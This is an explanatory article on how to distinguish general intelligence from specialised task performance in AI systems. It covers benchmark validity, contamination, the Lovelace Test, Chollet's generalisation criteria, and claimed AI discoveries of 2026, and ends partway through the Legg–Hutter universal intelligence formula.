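# How to tell general intelligence from specialised task performance in AI systems

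## The difference between doing one task well and being generally intelligent

A specialised, or narrow, artificial intelligence (AI) system does a single task or a small fixed set of tasks, such as playing chess or estimating from a chest X-ray how likely a patient is to have pneumonia. Its developers build and test it only for those tasks. A generally intelligent system would handle a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody prepared it for, much as a person does. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system with roughly human breadth of ability, though researchers have never agreed on exactly what would qualify.

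The term "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in an article about military technologies. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts that Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributed the term's popularity to colleagues who thought the field had become too focused on single tasks such as games.

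### Proficiency and generality

Proficiency is how well a system does a given task, usually measured against people. Generality is the range of tasks it can do or learn to do. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) treats the two as separate dimensions, performance (depth) and generality (breadth).

Musser, in the September 2026 magazine article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator and an early large language model (LLM). The calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it can do nothing else. Morris and colleagues do not count calculator software as AI. An LLM is a model trained mainly to predict text, which people can then ask to do many things. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3, which OpenAI released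 in 2020, could translate, answer trivia questions, unscramble words and use an invented word in a sentence after a single definition. A calculator can do none of these tasks, but it would have beaten GPT-3 at arithmetic. GPT-3 got two-digit additions right every time, but only about one in ten additions or subtractions with five-digit numbers.

Later models became much better at arithmetic. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, got 98.4% of additions exactly right to 15 significant digits. GPT-3's trouble with sums showed low proficiency at arithmetic, but little about how many kinds of task the model could take on.

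Performance and generality are not quite independent, though. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, so how broad a system looks depends on the level chosen. GPT-3 looks broad by a beginner's standard but rather narrow by a professional's. Their scheme also has five grades of AI performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace these two with five levels, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains depend on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse they are. Using more levels seems better, because a model that drafts letters and writes code is broader than a chess program but may still be much narrower than a person.

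### How four kinds of system work

A specialised system may follow rules that people wrote by hand, or it may learn its one task from examples. To build the pneumonia detector, developers collect thousands of X-rays and label each one by whether the patient had the disease. A neural network, in effect a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, turns each image into a number between 0 and 1. Training software compares that number with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. The developers then test the network on X-rays they held back from training. The finished system can only return a probability of pneumonia, even when given an X-ray of a broken wrist. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) describes this limitation as typical of narrow AI systems, which people generally have to reprogram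 or reconfigure if the context or task changes even a little.

An LLM is a neural network too, and its main training task is just as specific. It has to predict what comes next in a given stretch of text. Developers run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust its weights to improve its predictions. To produce an answer, software adds the predicted word, or piece of a word, to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. An LLM can do a broad range of tasks because a user can state the task in the text itself. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 an instruction, sometimes with one worked example and sometimes with ten to a hundred, followed by a new case to complete. They did not change the weights. They left open whether the model learned a task on the spot or recognised one from its training, and much of the later argument about generality concerns that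 question. Developers now also train LLMs to follow instructions and solve problems, and connect them to other software. An LLM or similar model is a general model if a company offers it for open-ended use rather than for one field.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that predicting words is a special task that can lead to broader abilities, because doing it well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. His objection is about how efficiently a system gains its abilities, so it could be correct even if Agüera y Arcas is right about how many abilities an LLM ends up with.

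A retrieval-only tool finds existing passages and shows them. PubMed, the US government's search service for biomedical articles, is one example. Such a tool builds an index in advance that lists which documents contain each word. When a query comes in, it looks up the words, ranks the documents by how well they match and shows the best ones. Newer search engines also convert queries and passages into lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar, so a search for "heart attack" can find an article on myocardial infarction. However well it ranks passages, the tool writes nothing new, so if the answer depends on combining two articles, the reader has to combine them.

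Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines search with an LLM. The software turns the user's question into one or more searches, fetches the passages that match best, and places them in the LLM's input with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. To write the answer, the LLM has to select the relevant passages and handle any conflicts between them. It can infer a conclusion that no single source states, but it can also get a source wrong.

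The AI assistants that doctors now consult at work, such as OpenEvidence, are RAG systems, which do more than search the medical literature. Suppose a doctor asks which antibiotic suits a patient who has weak kidneys and takes a blood thinner. One document may cover the infection, another the interaction with the blood thinner, and a third the dose for weak kidneys. A search engine would return the three documents, while a RAG assistant returns a recommendation for this patient that may appear in none of them. Only experiments can show how much of the recommendation's quality comes from the documents and how much from the LLM.

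### A test score and the ability behind it

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score records performance, meaning what a system did on one occasion. A capability is what the system would reliably succeed at under suitable conditions, and researchers can only infer it. Performance can fall far below capability. In the GPT-5 arithmetic results, the model got 97.8% of multiplications exactly right with the most reasoning allowed, but only 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Anyone who had seen only the lower figure would have concluded that GPT-5 could not multiply. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* uses the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance and underlying competence to make the general point that a test's incidental demands can mask competence.

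Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score supports a claim about the ability the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of their benchmark's construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on it would not predict success with larger numbers. Besides poorly chosen questions, three things commonly make a score a poor measure of a capability: contamination, shortcuts and the harness.

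Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Brown and colleagues looked for such overlaps in 2020 and found that they had little effect on most of GPT-3's scores but may have inflated a few. Contamination was also one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a leading programming test in which models repair real faults in public software. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI (2026) found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human repair, or exact details of the problem, for certain tasks. The benchmark's scores could also be too low. OpenAI reviewed the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected working repairs.

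A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on a test but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case, a pneumonia detector that did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the image, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there, but it had learned little about pneumonia itself. Held-back scans from the same hospitals could not have exposed this, because the same cue worked on them.

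Systems built on LLMs also get right answers for bad reasons. *DataTrace* (2026) tested how well data agents could trace a fault to its cause. These agents are models that work through a problem in steps using software tools. Depending on the model, 15% to 23% of the correct answers had no grounding in the evidence. More capable models did not have a reliably lower rate, so a rising score does not mean the problem is going away.

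The harness is the software around a model in a test, which controls the model's input, memory and tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark with one harness and 55.4% with another. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the gains of two to four points that papers often present as real advances in models. A poor connection between harness and benchmark can also hide most of what a model can do. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness whose score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when a complete adapter replaced a minimal one.

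The typical effect looks smaller than in these striking cases. In the larger of two task sets in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, eight of twelve differences between two harnesses on the same model were within five points, and which harness did better depended on the model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared results across many benchmarks and found that the choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of harness. A large gap between two models is therefore probably not caused by the harness, but a gap of a few points easily could be.

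### From Deep Blue to the "AGI era"

The famous AI victories of the past did not show general intelligence, for a different reason. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Both machines were as good as their results suggested, but chess turned out to require less general intelligence than many people had assumed. Deep Blue won by searching through vast numbers of positions and rating them with a formula that its designers had tuned for chess. Morris and colleagues classify it as narrow AI that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

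Watson did a single task, giving short answers to short clues, but it looked broader because *Jeopardy!* clues can be about anything. Morris and colleagues list it as narrow too, and IBM later tried to use it in medicine without the same success. A win shows generality only if no narrower method could have won, and people have been poor at judging that in advance.

General models are harder to dismiss on these grounds, since a single one can do thousands of things. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The company did not officially call the model AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).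 Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that he had already said so once that year, that he had called the milestone senseless in August, and that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

Neither man named a test that a system must pass to count as AGI. Brockman did point to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra scored 98.6% on it. But according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called the result meaningful progress and added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". In the same article, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident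 that Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge by. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

Much of this disagreement is about the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the standard at roughly the intelligence of a median human. Walsh's standard is every human cognitive ability, while Agüera y Arcas declared AGI achieved in 2023, when LLMs were far weaker. Brockman and Walsh could accept all of Astra's scores and still give opposite answers. Some of the dispute is about facts, however. Experiments can show whether a model can learn something new or can only draw on what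 its training contained, whichever definition one prefers.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the problem. Comparing what a system does with what its designers intended can show that an ability goes beyond the design, but not how far. Mathematical definitions make the idea of generality exact but do not establish how general any real system is. Proposed tests are more useful for showing that a system lacks general intelligence than for confirming that it has it, since a pass may have a narrow explanation. Experiments with unfamiliar tasks address contamination most directly, because a model cannot recall an answer that was never in its training data. Statistical studies can show whether scores on many tasks rise and fall together. A common ability would be expected to produce this pattern, but other causes can produce it too.

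Medicine allows a closer comparison because people have applied specialised systems, retrieval-only tools and general models to its problems. The record of specialised systems shows how well their high proficiency holds up in new hospitals and with new patients. Experiments that vary which documents a model can access help separate inference from retrieval. Blinded comparisons, in which judges do not know which system wrote which answer, can show whether a general model's answers are better than those of a clinical reference tool, at least on the questions studied. Trials with doctors and patients show whether an advantage in testing remains when people use the system.

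## When a capability goes beyond what a system was designed to do

A system that does something its makers never planned looks less like a narrow tool. Ada Lovelace gave the classic reason for doubting that this can happen in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that holds for every computer, any intelligence in a machine's output belongs to the people who programmed it.

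### Turing's reply to Lovelace

The mathematician Alan Turing answered Lovelace a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed that she had no evidence of machines that originate things, but denied that this made such machines impossible. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the engine could have too, given the right program.

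Some critics say that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that people cannot be sure of their own originality either, since a person's original work may have grown from something a teacher taught them. Others say that a machine can never surprise us. Turing reported that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He expected his critics to answer that the machine deserved no credit for this, and they would have had a point, because surprise depends on what the observer knows. Turing's paper describes a small program he wrote for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to untried numbers. An outsider would have found the program completely unpredictable, but nobody would call it intelligent.

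Turing's better argument concerns machines that learn. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it, so it is odd to insist that the machine does only what its teacher ordered. He pointed out in a footnote that Lovelace never used the word "only".

Turing also compared machines and minds to a pile of nuclear fuel. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but if the pile is above the critical size, the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds are below the critical size and give back less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few can turn a single idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. In this comparison, originality is a matter of degree and depends on how much comes out relative to how much people put in. This is still a good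 way to think about an AI system's discoveries.

### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, thought Turing had let machines off too lightly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they called his reply to Lovelace "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. Computers surprise people, they argued, because people are careless or hardware fails, and neither is a case of a computer originating something. They also objected to Turing's famous test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, because it encourages programmers to build tricks. Their alternative depends on what the machine's makers can explain. As the survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) states it, an artificial agent A, with a human designer H, passes the Lovelace Test if and only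 if:

- A produces an output o.
- The output is not a fluke caused by a hardware error, but comes from processes that A can repeat.
- H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o by appeal to A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

Whether a system passes depends almost entirely on the requirement about explanation, which people have criticised for opposite reasons. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the complaint that no machine could ever pass, because anyone with the resources to build a system could also explain its output, given enough time. According to this complaint, the same is true of a learning system, because its designer can work out what data it would have needed.

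The other complaint is that the test is far too easy to pass. Nobody can trace in useful detail how the billions of weights in a modern neural network lead to one particular sentence, so the network would pass. An X-ray classifier would also pass if it made a reproducible mistake that nobody could explain.

These complaints rely on different ideas of what an explanation is. Engineers can explain an LLM's sentence in general terms by describing the network, the training text and the method of predicting words. If that counts as an explanation, no LLM can meet the definition, but almost every LLM meets it if an explanation has to show why the model wrote this sentence and not another. The definition does not settle which kind is needed.

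In an interview, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord responded to the black-box complaint by saying that it hardly matters whether people can follow a network's workings if they already understand the function it is learning. Keeping a car in its lane is a simple function, and perfect play at Go is too, in principle, since an exhaustive search would find it with enough time. A novel is different because nobody has an algorithm for writing a good one. He said a machine that wrote a novel "of the right sort" would get his attention, once he had checked that nobody had stored the passages in the machine beforehand.

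This reply does stop networks from passing just because they are opaque, but it changes the test from whether the designers can explain the output to whether people have a method for the task. Someone must also judge which novels are of the right sort. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) instead treats models that learn without expert labels as closer to passing, but requires that a system recognise itself as the originator of its work. That seems to add a test of self-awareness, which is separate from what the system can do.

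The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a simpler objection. People originate something in nearly every conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the occasion. If that is enough, an ordinary conversation already tests for origination. Otherwise, Bringsjord and his colleagues need to explain what else they require.

Riedl dropped the requirement about explanation. In his Lovelace 2.0 Test, a human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and sets constraints in ordinary language. One of his examples asks for a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy, and the girl saves the world with help from a talking cat. The system passes that round if the evaluator accepts the result as a story that meets the constraints. A referee can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person, and the work need only be as good as an unskilled amateur's.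 With enough odd constraints, there is unlikely to be an existing work that the system could copy.

Each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another each round until the system fails. The system's score is the average round in which it failed, across all evaluators. Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, which is actually one fewer, but the ranking of systems is the same. There is no pass mark, so the test can show that one system is more capable than another but not that either is intelligent. Riedl wrote in 2014 that no existing story generator could pass. Any of today's chatbots can write the story about the talking cat in seconds, so only much harder sets of constraints would now separate the best systems.

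Experiments named after Lovelace do not always test origination. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) asked 46 people in Poland with a background in cognitive or computer science to tell images by OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from human art. Under some conditions they did no better than chance, and they liked the AI images about as much as the human art. But Gajewska took the AI images from those OpenAI had chosen to publish, and paired each with a similar human painting. The study therefore shows that hand-picked AI images can pass for human art, but it did not examine whether the designers could explain them.

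### Counting what the developers knew

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet considers what went into a system before it was tested. He begins with why people misjudge chess programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have learned many other things the same way. That inference fails for a program, because its skill may come from the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks.

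In "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is success in situations that the system has not met. Developer-aware generalisation is success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photographs and writes rules by hand to pick out the cats. The program has learned nothing from any photograph, so in one sense every picture is new to it. But the rules contain what the engineer learned from those thousand, so only pictures outside that collection are a fair test. Developer-aware generalisation thus counts the developer as part of the system. An attraction of this criterion is that it requires knowing what the system and its developers have already met, but not how the network works inside.

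Chollet also separates degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position does not generalise at all, because it faces no uncertainty. A classifier that recognises cats in new photographs similar to those it was trained on has local generalisation. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have broad generalisation. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 he thought only living things could do this. He turned these ideas into a formula for skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

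The criterion is demanding for an LLM. Its training data includes much of what people have ever put online, far more than its developers could read, so hardly anyone can say which situations are new to it. A bigger benchmark does not solve this. Chollet objects that when a test is made of many tasks, developers know those tasks in advance and can train for them, so the test still measures particular skills.

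Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose roughly that a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it tried. Much of the paper is about what "trying" could mean for an LLM. Their account helps to separate having a capability from using it. A model can still translate Portuguese while somebody is using it to write code, just as a person who can swim still has that ability while asleep.

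This definition doesn't mention what the developers intended, so whether a system has a capability is a separate question from whether that capability exceeds the design. The word "reliably" also matters, because one brilliant result may show very little about a capability if there were also a thousand failures that nobody reported. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) call abilities "multi-track dispositions to succeed". On that view, we would expect someone with a real ability to show it in more than one kind of situation.

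### If a model was designed to predict text

Whether an LLM's capability goes beyond its design depends on how the design is described, and there are two accurate descriptions. Translating a poem, repairing software and proving a theorem all go beyond the main training task, which is predicting the next word. But the product that the company sells is a general assistant that tries to do whatever the user asks, and nothing goes beyond that design.

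Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) take the first view in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argue that narrow systems do tasks their engineers picked in advance, and that a system trained on many tasks is still narrow if the engineers picked them all. They consider LLMs different because a user can describe a new task in the prompt. For example, a user can define "equiantonyms" as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take", and ask the model for some. Another example is translation between two languages for which the training data contained no example translations. They accept that the models of 2023 had many flaws, but say that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence.

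Agüera y Arcas still holds this view, and told Musser in 2026 that language is an "AGI-complete" task, a gateway to much broader abilities. People do not work this way, since some patients who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. He replies that LLMs have no clean separation between language and reasoning. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a *Nature* commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks similarly argue that some AI systems are now generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

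Marcus and Davis answered Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 essay within about a week, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). Some of their evidence is now out of date, such as LLMs' inability to multiply five-digit numbers. One argument that has lasted better is that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many law exams GPT-4 had seen in training, so its exam results were hard to interpret. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had conceded part of this, writing that developers often tune models to the exact types of question on an exam.

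The other argument is that inventions often outgrow their purpose. Engineers built graphics chips for video games, and the chips turned out to be good for training neural networks. The World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers and is now widely used for shopping. Neither is generally intelligent, so it seems right that exceeding a design is not enough for general intelligence. But people had to write new software before a graphics chip could train a network, while someone with an unusual task for an LLM may only have to describe it. Bringsjord makes a related distinction in the Mind Matters interview. He uses "MacGyver creativity", after the television hero who improvises tools, for cases in which the machine itself takes something that people made for one purpose and does something completely different with it. The chips and the web do not qualify because people found the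 new uses for them.

Since 2023 the objection about training has become stronger. Companies now also train models on large numbers of instructions with good responses, and on problems whose answers software can check. Even the original task of predicting text gave models a good deal of practice at translation, arithmetic and legal argument, because the internet contains examples of all three. So it makes more sense to check for each task whether the training data or the later training covered it. Counting everything except word prediction as beyond the design is too generous.

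### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers once hoped to find unplanned abilities by watching LLMs as they got bigger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tests, including arithmetic, scores stayed near zero or near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply, which researchers would not have predicted from the small models alone.

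*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes much of the apparent suddenness of new abilities to how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it gets the whole answer right is *p*⁵. If *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. If only perfect answers earn credit, the model's score stays near zero and then leaps, even though the model was improving all along. With partial credit, the leap mostly disappears. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accepted this and took it as evidence that general intelligence comes in degrees.

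The jumps were partly real, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to most people. But the dispute was about whether researchers could predict an ability from smaller models, which has little to do with whether developers planned for the task. GPT-3's developers, for example, deliberately tested it on arithmetic. An ability can appear suddenly or improve smoothly whether or not anyone had the task in mind. The dispute is now mainly of historical interest.

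### Five questions to ask about a claimed case

A claim that a system has gone beyond its design usually runs several claims together. The arguments since Lovelace suggest five questions that separate them:

- Did the developers foresee the task? If they trained the system for it, success may show great proficiency but says little about breadth.
- Was the answer already available? The system may have found it in its training data, in a document it fetched or in something a user typed. Parts of an answer can be available too.
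- How far did people steer? They may have chosen the problem, suggested the approach, corrected mistakes along the way or picked the best of many results.
- Did one system do it? A company may have several models, and it is easy to credit one with what another did.
- Does the ability carry over to other tasks? Descartes wrote in 1637 that machines might match people at some things but would fail at others, and so betray a lack of understanding.

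It has already mattered whether a single system produced a result. In September 2026, within days of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that a more capable internal model generated the proof. Astra then helped to put it into a form that a computer could check. The result shows what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it is not evidence that Astra could have found the proof. The AGI Society is similarly cautious about the Lovelace Test, for which it lists only evidence from earlier GPT models.

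The answers to all five questions can be matters of degree. People may steer the system a little or a lot, and an ability may carry over to a neighbouring problem but no further. A discovery can also be new and still show almost no generality.

### Move 37

The best-known example is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that some commentators first took it for a mistake. According to DeepMind, the program had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game.

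AlphaGo could not have copied the move in any simple sense, nobody steered the program during the game, and a single system chose the move. But DeepMind had built AlphaGo to play Go well, and it could do nothing else. Robert Marks, who interviewed Bringsjord for Mind Matters, said he would call AlphaGo creative if it could play draughts without further programming. Bringsjord regarded even that as mere problem-solving, since both games have the same formal structure. AlphaGo could not play draughts in any case. Its successor AlphaZero mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, but DeepMind trained it separately on each.

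Move 37 therefore shows that a narrow system can produce something new to people. By itself, a surprising result is poor evidence of generality.

### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

In mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and software confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. This check does not show whether the proof is interesting or where its ideas came from, so the five questions remain open.

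The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

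Claude could not have copied the proof, because nobody had one, though it may well have drawn on known methods, as human mathematicians do. It also had human guidance. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In Turing's terms, a person put in some of the important ideas and the machine returned a great deal more. How much Claude would have achieved with a less expert partner is unclear. The same work also proves the generalised hypothesis for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but that problem is closely related to the original, so the result does not show that the ability carries over to another subject.

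Proving theorems was not an unforeseen task either, since AI companies want their models to be good at mathematics and train them on it. But the developers could not have supplied the answer. Both points hold for all the mathematical results here, so they are much better evidence against copying than evidence that a model has gone beyond the tasks its developers had in mind.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis involved less steering. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, in which a computer must set *n* variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which mentions up to three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods had reduced that number, but the exponent still grew in proportion to *n*, and the hypothesis was that it always would. For example, if the exponent grew only like the square root of *n*, 10,000 variables would take about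 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for about 25 years to argue that other problems are hard.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that its AI had found. Anthropic also posted a refutation, and reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. People had posed the problem, but by Anthropic's account nobody supplied the main idea. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The ingredients may have been available for years, but generations of experts had not combined them, and a simpler proof is much easier to find once someone has shown that a proof exists. Two companies' models also found refutations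 separately, which makes a fluke unlikely.

A single discovery doesn't show how often a model fails, but OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives a better idea. The company posted 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Many of these were problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and hardly any person could hope to make progress on 372 of them, so the 9% is not comparable to a low exam mark.

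A single prompt gives people little room to steer the system on any one problem, although people still chose the problems and decided what to post. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

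Of these cases, the manuscripts are the best evidence that an ability carries over, because one model made progress on hundreds of different problems. Those problems were all mathematical, so the results don't show whether the same model could run a small business or learn an unfamiliar game. They do count against Goertzel's complaint to Musser in September that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Other models produced these proofs, so he could be right about Astra, but the complaint no longer looks convincing as a description of AI in general.

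### The disputed enzyme discovery

Establishing what an AI system did can be much harder outside mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. As of early October nobody knew what the new enzyme system does.

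Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic had already said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

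If Anthropic is right about its data, Claude did not get the answer from the Copenhagen conversations, but it could still have drawn on other sources, such as published papers that pointed in the same direction. Mestre's main suspicion is that people steered the search, which they could have done without seeing anyone's unpublished work. They could have chosen the databases, said what sort of enzyme to look for, or picked one promising candidate from a long list. A complete record of the instructions and the candidates people rejected would probably show how much they contributed.

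Whether the 950 agents count as one system is partly a matter of definition. They were copies of the same model, so treating them as one seems reasonable, provided that the credit goes to the whole arrangement and not to a single run of Claude. Searching DNA for unusual enzymes is a fairly specialised job, and finding something whose function is unknown does not yet show that Claude's ability carries over to the rest of a biologist's work.

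## Mathematical definitions of generality

Abilities carry over to other tasks to different degrees, and several researchers have proposed formulas to measure this. Each formula requires someone to choose which tasks count and how much. The best-known formulas also differ in whether they score a system on everything it can do or mainly on what it learned efficiently.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, one of the people who coined the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence. They condensed them into one, which equates intelligence with how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned this into a formula:

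Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. It could be a program or a person pushing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. After each action it returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V also lies between 0 and 1.
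- E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has a high one.
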